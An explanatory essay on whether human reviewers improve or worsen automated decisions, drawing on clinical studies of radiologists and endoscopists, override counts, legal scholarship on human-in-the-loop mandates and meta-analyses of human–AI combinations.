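# When does human involvement make automated decisions worse? The search for a test that policy could use

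## What is the question, and who is asking it?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make or propose decisions that people used to make alone, such as whether a scan shows disease, whether a claimant gets a benefit or whether a defendant is released before trial. Many laws require a person to review these decisions or make the final one, mostly in the hope that the person will catch the software's mistakes. Sometimes people do, but sometimes they replace correct outputs with wrong ones, and the final decisions are worse than the software would have made alone. Lawmakers who want to prevent this without losing the benefit of human review need a way to tell the two situations apart, and nobody has yet written a general one into policy.

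### One scan, read three ways

A small child who arrives at an emergency department with stomach pain may have intussusception, in which a length of bowel slides inside the next and can lose its blood supply. Ultrasound detects it reliably, but many hospitals have nobody to do one at night, so doctors often start with an abdominal X-ray. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, tested software that reads those X-rays. They used images of 158 children from two hospitals that had supplied no training data; ultrasound had shown that 49 of the children had the condition. Three radiologists, two of them trainees, read the images unaided, then read them again six months later with the software's output.

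A reader can go wrong here in two ways. A miss is a sick child whom the reader clears, and a false alarm is a healthy child whom the reader flags. In round numbers, and averaging over the three radiologists, the results were these:

| Who reads the X-ray | Misses, among 49 sick children | False alarms, among 109 healthy children |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 25 | 25 |
| Software alone | 9 | 20 |
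| Radiologist with the software | 26 | 8 |

Whether the software helped the radiologists and whether the radiologists helped the software are different questions. The software clearly helped the radiologists, whose false alarms fell by two thirds while they missed about as many sick children as before. The answer to the second question is much less favorable. Compared with the software alone, the radiologist with the software raised 12 fewer false alarms but missed 17 more sick children. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary ultrasound, whereas a miss can end in a perforated bowel. On these figures, a hospital that worried mainly about misses would send every child the software flagged to ultrasound and would not let the radiologist veto the scan.

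The mix of patients matters too. Nearly a third of the children in this sample were sick. If the same error rates held in a clinic where fewer than about a quarter were, the false alarms avoided would outnumber the extra misses, and the radiologist with the software would make fewer errors in total than the software alone. Nothing about the doctor or the software would have changed. (Three readers and 49 sick children are also a thin basis for any hospital's policy, and a doctor on duty would examine the child as well as the X-ray.)

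Human involvement can also make decisions about scans more accurate. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025) covers children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones brittle. The software alone judged 74.8% of examinations correctly, the radiologists alone 83.4%, and the radiologists with the software 90.7%. The software improved the radiologists' accuracy even though it was less accurate than they were alone. Researchers call this complementarity, which means that the combined decision (the final decision when both a person and an algorithm contribute) is more accurate than either alone.

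Complementarity, where people and software together do better than either alone, is not the normal result. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) collected seven clinical datasets with scores for clinicians alone, software alone and the two together. They found complementarity in three of the seven datasets, five of which used simulated software. Orthopaedists reading spinal X-rays scored 79% alone and 88% with software that scored 78% by itself. Radiologists reading knee scans scored 76% alone and 77% with software that scored 80% by itself.

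Most research does not report all three figures. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies, of which eleven compared software with human readers, six compared readers with and without software, and only four did both. The first kind of comparison helps show whether software could replace some of the readers' work, and the second helps show whether it is a good tool, but neither alone can show whether readers improve on the software.

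### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

A human in the loop takes part in individual decisions that an algorithm also informs or proposes, like a radiologist who reads each X-ray with the software's output in view. A human on the loop supervises a running system and can step in, but does not approve each decision. In full automation, the human is out of the loop, and the algorithm's output takes effect with nobody involved in the individual case.

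The older debate about robotic weapons uses the same vocabulary. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted weapons by whether they fire only on a human command, fire under an operator who can override them, or fire with no human input. It sensibly also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if it had an operator on the loop whose supervision was too limited to matter. Supervision can be minimal even in weapons the report classed as automatic, a step short of full autonomy. By one expert's account, the operator of one such system, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells, had half a second to use a veto.

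So the label indicates the person's place in the process but very little about what they can do there. Legal usage is even looser. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines the term to cover anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision, including a supervisor who can intervene in it and an official who merely rubber-stamps it. The definition is deliberately broad because the laws the paper studies often put people into a process without any check that they can do the job.

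### Why the averages do not settle it

Even when software beats the doctor on average, the doctor can still improve its decisions, as some arithmetic shows.

Suppose software reads 90 of 100 scans correctly, and a doctor working alone reads 80 correctly. The doctor correctly reads 6 of the 10 scans that the software gets wrong, but misreads 16 of the 90 that it gets right, so the two disagree on 22 scans. An override is a final decision that follows the doctor's judgment against the software's. It is right if the software was wrong, and harmful if the software was right. Whether the doctor makes the final decisions better or worse than the software's alone depends on which of those 22 scans the doctor overrides.

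| What the doctor does | Right overrides | Harmful overrides | Final decisions correct, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Overrides only when very sure | 5 | 2 | 93 |
| Overrides freely | 5 | 9 | 86 |
| Always overrides | 6 | 16 | 80 |

In every row, the doctor alone is 80% accurate and the software alone is 90% accurate. Their combined score could in principle be as low as 74%, if the doctor made every harmful override and no helpful one, or as high as 96%, if the doctor did the reverse. The two averages are therefore not enough to determine whether the doctor should stay. That depends on whether the doctor, though less accurate overall, can tell when to override the software. The doctor must also be right in some cases where the software is wrong. If the doctor's 20 mistakes had included all 10 of the software's, no override could have helped.

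The third row is awkward for policy because two evaluators can both calculate correctly and reach different conclusions. One compares the doctor with the software (86 correct decisions in every hundred) to the doctor without it (80) and reports a success. The other compares the same 86 to the software alone (90) and reports that involving the doctor leads to four fewer correct decisions in every hundred.

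"The doctor with the software" can also describe several different arrangements. Usually, the person sees the software's advice and makes the final decision, which requires them to sort good advice from bad. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares this with a procedure in which the person and the software judge each case independently before a person approves the final choice. The independent procedure did better, even when people in the advice procedure also received explanations, except where human accuracy was no better than a coin flip. A poor combined score may therefore be due to the procedure rather than the person.

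### Two legal arguments

This is a policy question as well as a technical one for hospitals, because legislatures are writing people into automated decisions. The Social Science Research Council's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* describes sector-specific bills that call for a human in the loop as a significant trend in the United States since 2025. Legal scholars have criticized this practice on two grounds.

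Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, thinks the law has its presumption backwards. Lawmakers insist more firmly on human involvement as the stakes of a decision rise, even where the evidence favours the machine. *Automation Rights* (Lobel, 2024) proposes a right to demand automation, and a duty to adopt it, where it outperforms human action. It would also have the law prohibit human intervention in some circumstances. Lobel's earlier article, *The Law of AI for Good* (2023), states the idea most plainly: the law should keep people out of the loop when their entry would "diminish the benefits of automation and bring error and bias".

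Much of the argument concerns a double standard. Critics of an algorithm, Lobel says, point to its failures in absolute terms, as if the alternative made none. The fair question is how it compares with the people who do the work now, and *Automation Rights* lists six axes for the comparison:

1. current performance in reaching the desired outcome (accuracy, consistency, safety and speed);
2. the ability to operate at scale and to reach the people who need the service;
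3. opacity, and how far anyone can explain the decision;
4. how easily anyone can trace and detect failures;
5. the prospects for learning and improvement;
6. the liability rules that apply.

This is a reasonable list of things to look at, but it is not yet a test. Lobel sets no threshold on any of the six axes and does not say how to trade one against another, for instance when the more accurate system is also harder to explain. A shorter version of the argument, Lobel's *The Case for Automation Rights* (2024), adds a seventh factor, the protection of rights and liberties, but sets no thresholds either. Lobel comes closest to giving a number in a remark about self-driving cars. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman predicted that the public would not accept cars that were merely "a lot safer" than human drivers. Lobel thinks that "a lot safer" ought to be enough, but does not say how much safer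 that is. The essay closes with Lobel's concession that the work of designing such laws has not begun.

The second gap is easier to overlook. The six axes all compare the machine with the human, which is the right comparison for deciding whether to replace a person with software. Deciding whether to ban human intervention requires comparing the software alone with the software plus a person, which none of the axes do. In the example of the 100 scans, the software beats the doctor by ten points, but banning a doctor who overrides it only when very sure would mean three fewer correct decisions. Lobel's 2023 sentence makes the right comparison for a ban, since it is about how a person's entry affects the result.

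Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who teach law at Richmond, Colorado and Michigan, take no collective position on whether people or machines should decide. They criticize regulators for responding to worries about an algorithm by adding a person and assuming that the person's strengths will cancel the algorithm's weaknesses. They call this the MABA-MABA trap.

The name MABA-MABA is an old engineering joke. In 1951 Paul Fitts, writing about air traffic control, listed what humans excel at in one column and what machines excel at in another. Machines got routine and repetitive work, and humans got improvisation. Later engineers renamed the columns "Men Are Better At" and "Machines Are Better At", and the initials became the name. The trap is to assume that a system containing both will have the strengths of both. It is tempting because the columns are roughly true, since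 people do handle strange cases better than most algorithms, and algorithms are more consistent than people. But a combined system can just as easily be as slow as a human and as rigid as a machine, and it creates opportunities for error that neither column lists.

Self-driving software follows a motorway well but copes badly with debris it can't identify, so the MABA-MABA solution is to hand control to the driver when debris appears. But a driver who has been sitting idle cannot take over in a fraction of a second. US road-safety investigators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had switched itself off less than one second before impact. The destroyer USS *John McCain* was in a collision that killed ten sailors in 2017 because two helmsmen did not realise which station was steering the ship. The notice showing this was in type too small for them to notice. The Navy charged the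 captain with homicide and later installed a modified version of the same navigation system on its other destroyers.

Lobel and Crootof's group cite each other and disagree on a narrow point. In 2023 Crootof and her co-authors knew of no law that banned a human from the loop, and noted an early draft by Lobel as a proposal for one. Lobel replied that critics of the human in the loop had failed to draw the obvious conclusion that a person who makes things worse should be removed. Crootof and her co-authors would first ask what the person was there to do, whether anyone had designed the system so that a person could do it, and whether accuracy was the goal (they list nine roles, several of which have nothing to do with accuracy). The results in *Beyond AI advice* give their caution some support, because they suggest that a bad combination may be repairable. But the results do not show that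 every bad combination can be repaired, and somebody bears the errors while repairs are made. On either view, someone has to find out whether the combined decision is in fact worse.

### What a usable test would have to specify

At least one regulator has reached the same conclusion. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls it a flawed assumption that combined systems work better, citing the MABA-MABA trap. It defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions. This is the right idea, but an official could not apply it as it stands, because it doesn't specify how to measure the improvement or what to compare the decisions with.

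Whoever chooses the measure has to decide which errors count and how much. With the children's X-rays, the choice between the software alone and the radiologist using it depended on how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. Anyone who compares them on accuracy alone is assuming, without saying so, that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

The baseline has to be the algorithm acting alone, because almost any decent software makes human oversight look like a success when the baseline is an unaided person. The comparison also has to specify a realistic person. Lobel objects to headlines that compare software with two highly trained radiologists working together, which is more than most patients will ever get. The choice of person matters a lot in Lee and colleagues' results, where the software raised the share of healthy children cleared from 55% to 93% for the first-year trainee,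 but only from 89% to 94% for the experienced specialist.

The next step is to choose a class of cases. "Radiology" is far too wide. Software did better than the radiologists at finding intussusception but worse on brittle bones, so one rule for both would be wrong about one of them. A class that is too narrow will contain too few cases to measure anything.

Any rule based on the test also needs a review date, whether it keeps the person or removes them, because the software can change. The intussusception software was an upgrade. Its developers had trained the first version on 746 patients and added 431 more. A finding that radiologists improved on the first version would be weak evidence of how they compare with the second. Lobel makes this point against people who write off a technology after one failure, but it applies equally to a mandate based on one success.

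Last, somebody has to decide, and the candidates have a stake in the answer. Crootof and colleagues point out that liability law gives a carmaker a reason to hand control back to the driver just before a crash, because the driver is then more likely to be blamed. A company in that position should not certify that its own human in the loop is useful. Lobel suggests that a safety agency could require automation once a system proves safer, or that courts could impose the same requirement through the standard of care in negligence cases. These tests would be quite different in practice, because an agency can demand results from thousands of cases before anyone is hurt, while a court sees one patient after the injury and has to work out whether the doctor should have overruled the machine.

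## What would show that a person is adding errors rather than catching them?

In the example of the 100 scans, whether the doctor added errors or caught them depended on the 22 scans that the doctor and the software read differently. The most direct test is to count how often, in real disagreements like these, the final decision followed whichever was right. Campagner and colleagues, who collected the seven clinical datasets, have worked out what that count has to show.

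### Eight things that can happen to a case

In any yes-or-no decision where the truth eventually comes out, the person's unaided judgment, the algorithm's answer and the final decision can each be scored 1 for right or 0 for wrong. In that order, the three scores form one of eight patterns. For example, 101 means the person was right, the algorithm was wrong and the final decision was right. The counts in the table come from radiologists in Italy who diagnosed knee MRI scans, saw the software's diagnosis and then either kept or changed their own.

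| Pattern | What happened | Knee readings |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | Both were right, and so was the final decision | 947 |
| 101 | Right override: the doctor kept a right answer against the software | 202 |
| 011 | The doctor gave up a wrong answer for the software's right one | 46 |
| 001 | Both were wrong, and the doctor switched to the right answer | 1 |
| 110 | Both were right, and the doctor switched to a wrong answer | 11 |
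| 100 | The doctor gave up a right answer for the software's wrong one | 21 |
| 010 | Harmful override: the doctor kept a wrong answer against the software | 238 |
| 000 | Both were wrong, and so was the final decision | 82 |

The final decision is right in the patterns that end in 1, so its accuracy is P(111) + P(101) + P(011) + P(001), where P stands for the share of cases. The algorithm is right in the patterns with 1 in the middle, so its accuracy is P(111) + P(110) + P(011) + P(010). Subtract the second sum from the first, and the two patterns they share drop out:

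**final accuracy − algorithm accuracy = P(101) + P(001) − P(010) − P(110)**

P(001) and P(110) cover cases in which the person and the algorithm agreed and the final decision went against both. There is little reason to do that on a yes-or-no question, and a hospital can prevent it by reopening a case only when the two disagree. If the final decision always follows the person and the algorithm when they agree, only right overrides minus harmful ones remain, so the person improves on the algorithm if and only if overrides are right more often than wrong.

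Campagner and colleagues were looking for complementarity, which requires the combined decision to beat the person as well as the algorithm. Their version therefore adds the condition that the algorithm is more accurate than the person. A combined decision that beats the algorithm then also beats the person, so the override count is enough to test for complementarity. When the person is more accurate, complementarity depends instead on whether the person gave way to the algorithm rightly (011) more often than wrongly (100). But for the narrower question of whether a person adds errors to a system that could run without them, the override count is enough whichever of the two is more accurate.

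The identity also makes record-keeping easier. P(101) + P(001) is the share of cases in which the algorithm was wrong and the final decision right, and P(010) + P(110) is the share in which the algorithm was right and the final decision wrong. An auditor therefore needs only the algorithm's output, the final decision and the correct answer to work out whether people are adding errors. Few workplaces record what the person would have decided alone, but this test doesn't require it. The correct answer can be much harder to get, since nobody learns whether a refused borrower would have repaid. The unaided judgment is still worth recording because it distinguishes people who stick with a wrong answer from people who are persuaded to give up a right one, and those problems need different fixes.

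### Knee scans and colon polyps

Of 1,548 knee readings, the software got 1,242 right, the radiologists alone got 1,181 right, and the final decisions were right in 1,196. Seeing the software's answer helped the radiologists get 15 more readings right, but their final decisions were still right in 46 fewer readings than the software alone. Overrides account for 36 of those 46, since 202 were right and 238 were harmful. The other ten come from 12 readings in which a radiologist changed a diagnosis that the software agreed with, which was a mistake in 11 of them.

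If every override were a coin toss, a gap at least as wide as 202 to 238 would occur about one time in ten. The uncertainty is larger than that suggests because a small group of radiologists read the same scans, so the readings are not independent. Anyone who wrote this test into a rule would have to specify how big a deficit counts as failing and how many overrides are needed to tell whether someone has failed.

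A study of colonoscopy produced a very different count. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) showed 21 endoscopists 504 video clips of growths in the bowel. The endoscopists judged whether each growth was an adenoma, which can turn cancerous, and their answers were checked against laboratory analysis of the tissue. They judged the clips first without the software's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with it. Campagner and colleagues counted 954 overrides that were right and 251 that were harmful. The doctors' accuracy rose from 76.8% without the software to 80.2% with it, while the software's own accuracy was 72.9%.

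These doctors could tell, to a useful degree, when the software was likely to be wrong. It updated its diagnosis as the video played, and doctors took a flickering or missing label as a sign of low confidence. When they had disagreed with the software, they switched to its answer 89% of the time if its confidence looked very high and 28% of the time if it looked very low. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, described the ideal to Knowable Magazine as a radiologist who accepts the AI's answer every time it is right and dismisses it every time it is wrong. The endoscopists fell well short of that, but they were more likely to accept the software's answer when it was right than when it was wrong.

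However, the figure of 954 flatters them. The software's 72.9% treats every clip on which a doctor found its output uncertain, or did not notice it, as an error by the software. There were about 71 such clips per doctor, and they make up roughly half of the software's errors in the count. A doctor cannot override an answer that the software never gave. Reverberi and colleagues also had an automatic procedure read the software's display. On that reading the software was right on 79.3% of all the clips and gave no clear answer on about 6%. Toss a coin for those, and the software alone reaches about 82%, ahead of the doctors' 80.2%. (The doctors left about 2% of clips uncertain themselves. The same coin would take them to about 81%.)

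So this prominent example of successful human oversight may depend on a scoring convention. The convention is defensible because a system that cannot answer is of no use to the patient. But whoever runs the count must first define "the software alone" as a complete procedure that specifies an action for every case, even if that action is only to order another test.

### Seven counts and a trap

Here are all seven datasets. Where the software was simulated, the experimenters decided what advice the doctors would see.

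| Task | Software | Software alone | Doctors alone | Doctors with software | Right overrides | Harmful overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | simulated | 80% | 76% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | simulated | 70% | 59% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | simulated | 83% | 73% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Inflamed small bowel | simulated | 81% | 78% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
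| Ulcerative colitis | simulated | 80% | 83% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Spinal X-rays | real | 78% | 79% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Colorectal growths | real | 73% | 77% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

Complementarity appears in the last three rows, where right overrides outnumber harmful ones. In the first four rows, the software was more accurate than the doctors, and the doctors made its results worse by widely varying amounts. On bleeding risk, the final decisions were right 288 fewer times than the software's in about 5,100 readings. On the inflamed small bowel, the difference between 336 and 350 is too small to show whether the doctors made the results worse.

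Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the first four rows a "dominance trap". On their account, a strong algorithm can gradually make people less willing to correct it, so they let its rare mistakes through.

Their own counts don't fit this account well. If doctors had stopped overruling the software, they would often have given up right answers for its wrong ones, an error known as automation bias. But in the four failures, doctors who were right when the software was wrong kept their answer 86% of the time, compared with 64% in the successful colorectal study. They often kept wrong answers too, which looks like stubbornness rather than deference. The knee radiologists kept their own diagnosis in 91% of the disagreements in which they were right and in 84% of those in which they were wrong.

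If the software is more accurate than the doctor, there must be more cases that only the software gets right than cases that only the doctor gets right. For the knee scans, the numbers were 284 and 223. A radiologist who was equally likely to keep their own answer in both groups would therefore make more harmful overrides than correct ones. For the two to be equal, the radiologists had to keep their right answers at 1.27 times the rate they kept their wrong ones (284 divided by 223), but their actual ratio was 1.08. The ECG readers needed a ratio of about 2.1 and had about 1.5. They had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not enough to make up for the software's greater accuracy.

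All four failures come from simulated software, which limits what they show about any real product. The experimenters set the accuracy of the knee software at 80% and of the ECG software at 70%, but the override count also depends on which cases the software gets wrong. Doctors will look much better at supervising the software if its invented mistakes fall on cases they find easy than if they fall on hard ones. The four datasets are decent evidence that trained specialists can override good advice too often, but a hospital has to count its own cases to find out whether this happens with its own software.

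A person may also be blamed for errors that the order of work causes. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) describes the original knee and ECG experiments, which tried two orders. Some ECG readers had to commit to a diagnosis before they saw the software's, which is the order behind the counts in the table. Their final scores were between 63% and 69%. A second group, matched for expertise, saw the software's diagnosis along with the tracing and scored 82% or 83%. The software alone scored 70%. On knee scans, radiologists who saw the advice first scored between 81% and 86%, against 80% for the software.

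ECG readers made 71 right overrides and 102 harmful ones, but banning them on that basis would have ruled out a combination of readers and software that beat the software alone by twelve points. The count measures how people perform in one particular arrangement. If harmful overrides outnumber right ones, that is a reason to try another arrangement before removing anyone.

### Meehl's broken leg

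The hope that a person will catch the exceptions is much older than medical software. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared the judgment of clinicians with simple statistical formulas. He imagined a formula that predicts, with high confidence, that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula, because it leaves out events as rare as a broken leg, and this one will keep the professor at home.

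Campagner and colleagues formalize the example as a requirement that, among both the sick and the healthy, the person gets some cases right that the algorithm gets wrong. This requirement is very weak. All seven datasets contain cases that only the doctor got right, yet in four of them the doctors lowered accuracy. Such cases show only that a person could help. The override count shows whether people who think they have spotted a broken leg are usually right. On the knee scans, the doctors' overrides were right 202 times and wrong 238 times.

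The translation loses the distinction between knowing a decisive fact, as Meehl's observer does, and having a hunch that turns out to be right. The count treats both as correct overrides, so the total over many cases is the same either way. The distinction could still be useful for a rule, because a rule can require officials to name the fact that the algorithm lacked, which they can't do for a hunch.

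### Why nobody can skip the count

Counting overrides is slow and requires the true outcomes, but the example of the 100 scans showed that average accuracy can't replace it. Comparing confidence is more promising, but it comes with no guarantee either. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves this for shortcuts of this kind, such as following whichever judgment, the person's or the software's, has the higher stated confidence.

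Peng and colleagues make the generous assumption that the doctor and the software are both calibrated. Of all the patients to whom a calibrated doctor gives a 90% chance of being sick, exactly nine in ten are sick. A fixed rule then turns the doctor's and the software's probabilities into a yes or a no. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate party, whatever the mix of cases. This is a low bar, since a useful rule should beat the more accurate party. Even so, they show that the only reliable rules in effect always follow the same party, except when the other is completely certain.

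An invented clinic with 64 patients shows how a sensible rule can fail.

| Patients | Truth | Doctor's probability of illness | Software's probability of illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | healthy | 40% | 90% |
| 2 | sick | 40% | 100% |
| 27 | sick | 100% | 90% |
| 3 | healthy | 90% | 40% |
| 2 | sick | 100% | 40% |
| 27 | sick | 90% | 100% |

The doctor and the software are both perfectly calibrated. The doctor gives five patients a 40% chance of being sick, and two of them are. The doctor gives thirty others a 90% chance, and 27 of them are sick. The same holds for the software. If each calls everyone above 50% sick, each alone gets 59 of the 64 patients right. Following whoever is more confident gets only 58 right. For the three patients in the first row, this rule uses the software's 90% over the doctor's 40% and calls them sick, but all three are healthy. The fourth row goes wrong in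 the same way. Averaging the two probabilities also gets 58 right.

The software's 90% is accurate for the thirty patients who receive it as a group, but badly wrong for the three whom the doctor puts at 40%. Each party's predictions can be calibrated on their own and still be miscalibrated once they are sorted by the other party's predictions. Someone who had recorded outcomes for each pair of probabilities would have noticed that patients given 90% by one party and 40% by the other are always healthy, and could get all 64 right. Doing this requires data on how the two parties' judgments jointly relate to the truth, and the override count is the simplest summary of such data.

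Strictly, the theorem concerns rules that combine probabilities case by case, although Campagner and colleagues describe it as a result about overall accuracy. It also rules out a test based on averages, because averages contain less information. A calibrated party's probabilities determine its average accuracy, but not the other way round.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible mix of cases. It does not predict that people and software will usually do badly together, and the cases in real clinics are not chosen to make the rule fail. Combining opinions can also work well when the errors are independent, which is why a majority of jurors can be more reliable than one. But a doctor and software looking at the same image may not err independently, and people add problems of their own, such as correlation neglect (counting the software's advice as fresh evidence when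 it rests on facts they have already used). Peng and colleagues also prove their result only for yes-or-no decisions scored by accuracy. If the score is the squared error of a probability, averaging the two probabilities never does worse than the worse of the two.

The exception for certainty suggests letting one party decide by default and having the other step in only to correct obvious errors, as Meehl's observer does on seeing a leg in plaster. But the theorem requires certainty that is never wrong, and people who feel certain can still be wrong. When the endoscopists in Reverberi and colleagues' study worked unaided and rated their confidence "very high", they were right 85% of the time.

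### When some errors cost more than others

So far every error has counted the same, but some errors do more harm than others, so a person who adds errors can still reduce total harm. Suppose a person makes 50 overrides, of which 10 are right and 40 are harmful, for a net increase of 30 errors. If each right override prevents 5 units of harm and each harmful one causes 1, the right overrides prevent 50 units and the harmful ones cause 40, so total harm falls by 10 units.

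The general version weights each override by how much good or harm it does, then adds them up. With 10 right and 40 harmful overrides, the person improves the result if a right override does more than four times as much good as a harmful one does harm. Publishing this break-even ratio with the result lets people who disagree about the stakes see whether their disagreement changes the answer. For the children's X-rays, involving the radiologist meant 12 fewer false alarms but 17 more misses, so it helped only if a false alarm is at least 1.4 times as bad as a miss, which hardly anyone would accept.

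The direction of the overrides matters as much as the number. The 50 overrides in the example produce a net gain of 10 units if the person ordered one more test for patients the software would have sent home. Of those patients, 10 turned out to be ill and 40 had a test they did not need. Now suppose the same person sent home 50 patients whom the software had flagged, and was again right about 10 of them. The 10 right overrides avoid needless tests, a gain of 10 units, but the 40 wrong ones are missed illnesses, a loss of 200. The net result is a loss of 190 units. A log that records only whether each override was right or wrong would be identical in both cases, so it is no use when one kind of error does more harm than the other.

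Something like this happened among the endoscopists. The experts were worse than the novices at resisting wrong advice from the software, but Reverberi and colleagues suggest that the experts were being careful. They accepted a mistaken "adenoma" more readily than the novices did, and with the software's help they caught more adenomas but got no better at recognizing harmless growths. Mistaking a harmless growth for an adenoma is usually less serious than missing an adenoma.

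Weights make the test easier to rig. If correct overrides are given enough weight, almost anyone who makes at least one will pass, so whoever sets the weights should do so before seeing the counts.

### What the review itself costs

A person who passes the test may still not be worth the time. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) proposes calculating the net gain as Δ − λc, where Δ is the reduction in error compared with the person or the software alone, whichever does better, c is the cost of the interaction (in minutes, salaries or money), and λ is the smallest gain the institution will accept for each unit of cost. To find out whether a person improves on software that could run unaided, an institution should measure Δ against the software alone.

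Suppose the person who left everyone 10 units better off had to review 1,000 cases, at three minutes each, to find those 50 overrides. The review would have taken 50 hours, or five hours per unit gained. If a unit is one needless test, the review is worth it only if avoiding such a test justifies five hours of a doctor's time. The review also delayed all 1,000 patients, including the 950 whose decisions the person didn't change.

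Ferrario and colleagues suggest three ways to set λ. An institution can adopt a simple policy, such as adding a minute of review only if it reduces error by a stated amount. It can borrow a threshold from a field that already has one, as health economists do when they decide how much to pay for a year of healthy life. Or it can consult the experts and the people affected and write down its reasons. They don't recommend a value, and they expect institutions to choose different ones. They illustrate this with a fictional forensic examiner who compares voices on recordings using reliable software. Second looks improve the results slightly, but each has to survive cross-examination, and documenting them delays investigations and court hearings. They would let the laboratory pursue such improvements only when they add little work or delay.

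They also advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal target, because it is a relative standard. A poor doctor using poor software can pass if the two together do slightly better than either alone, and flawless software can never pass because nobody can improve on it. The override count shares the first weakness, since it can show that a person improves on the software but not whether the result is good enough to use on patients.

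The number of human judgments a review needs depends on how it is arranged. *Five Degrees of Separation*, by Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, counts them for each arrangement. If the doctor sees the software's answer from the start, every case takes one judgment. If the doctor must commit first and then reconsider, every case takes two. On the 1,548 knee readings, that makes 3,096 judgments, and the result was 46 fewer correct readings than the software produced alone. In a third arrangement, the doctors never see the software's answer, and a second doctor reads the case only when the first disagrees with the software. At the rate of disagreement in the knee data, this would take about 2,055 judgments, a third fewer than making every doctor decide twice. The paper puts the third arrangement's accuracy on knee scans at 87%, seven points above the software alone.

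## When do people make an accurate system's decisions worse, and why?

In four of the seven clinical datasets, doctors made the software's results worse, but seven datasets are too few to show how often this happens elsewhere. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

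### What 106 experiments found

The experiments scored performance on different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' g, an effect size. It is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread around the average), with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 percentage points. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

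| People with AI, compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The last row is most relevant to anyone deciding whether to take a person out of the loop, because its baseline is always AI alone. The −0.23 above it mixes experiments whose baseline was the AI with others whose baseline was the person. That figure also slightly understates how well the combination performs, because when people and AI perform about equally well, luck helps decide which scores higher, and the higher score becomes the baseline.

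Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows with an experiment that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) for different tasks. People distinguished real hotel reviews from fake ones 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with AI, which was still below the AI's own 73%. They classified 81% of bird photographs correctly alone and 90% with AI.

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Another, more mundane reason is that people who are less accurate than the AI start at a disadvantage, as the knee radiologists did. Someone who settled every disagreement with the AI by tossing a coin would score halfway between their own accuracy and the AI's, which is 64% on the reviews and 77% on the birds. The participants scored 5 points higher than that on the reviews and 13 points higher on the birds, so they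 did sort good advice from bad more successfully on the task they were better at. But on the reviews they had to score 9 points higher than coin tossing just to match the AI, whereas on the birds coin tossing would already have been 4 points more accurate than the AI.

The participants ranged from doctors to students to people doing small paid tasks online, but the tasks and systems varied less. About 85% of the effect sizes come from decisions with a fixed set of options, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The average effect size was −0.27 for fixed-option decisions and +0.19 for tasks such as writing or making images, although the second average comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. Telling people how confident the AI was, or why it gave its answer, made no significant difference.

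The results also vary widely. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation in results reflects something other than sampling error, such as differences in the task, the people or the system. The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor prediction for any particular hospital or benefits office. The +0.64 may be too high, because they found signs that journals had favored one kind of result in the comparison with people alone. They found no such signs in the comparison with the better party.

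### Do newer systems change the picture?

Most of these experiments predate today's language models, and many used simple classifiers. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) therefore caution in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the effect sizes may not hold for people working with current systems.

The original team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, has since tested this in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). AI agents searched for experiments with generative AI, read the papers and extracted the numbers. The October 2026 release covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. People with generative AI beat people alone by 0.53, but they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (a difference of −0.35, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The loss therefore persists, but it has not clearly grown, because this interval overlaps heavily with the earlier one.

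The second figure is based on much less evidence than the first, because only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come with a score for AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, two nearly separate bodies of research showed the same pattern.

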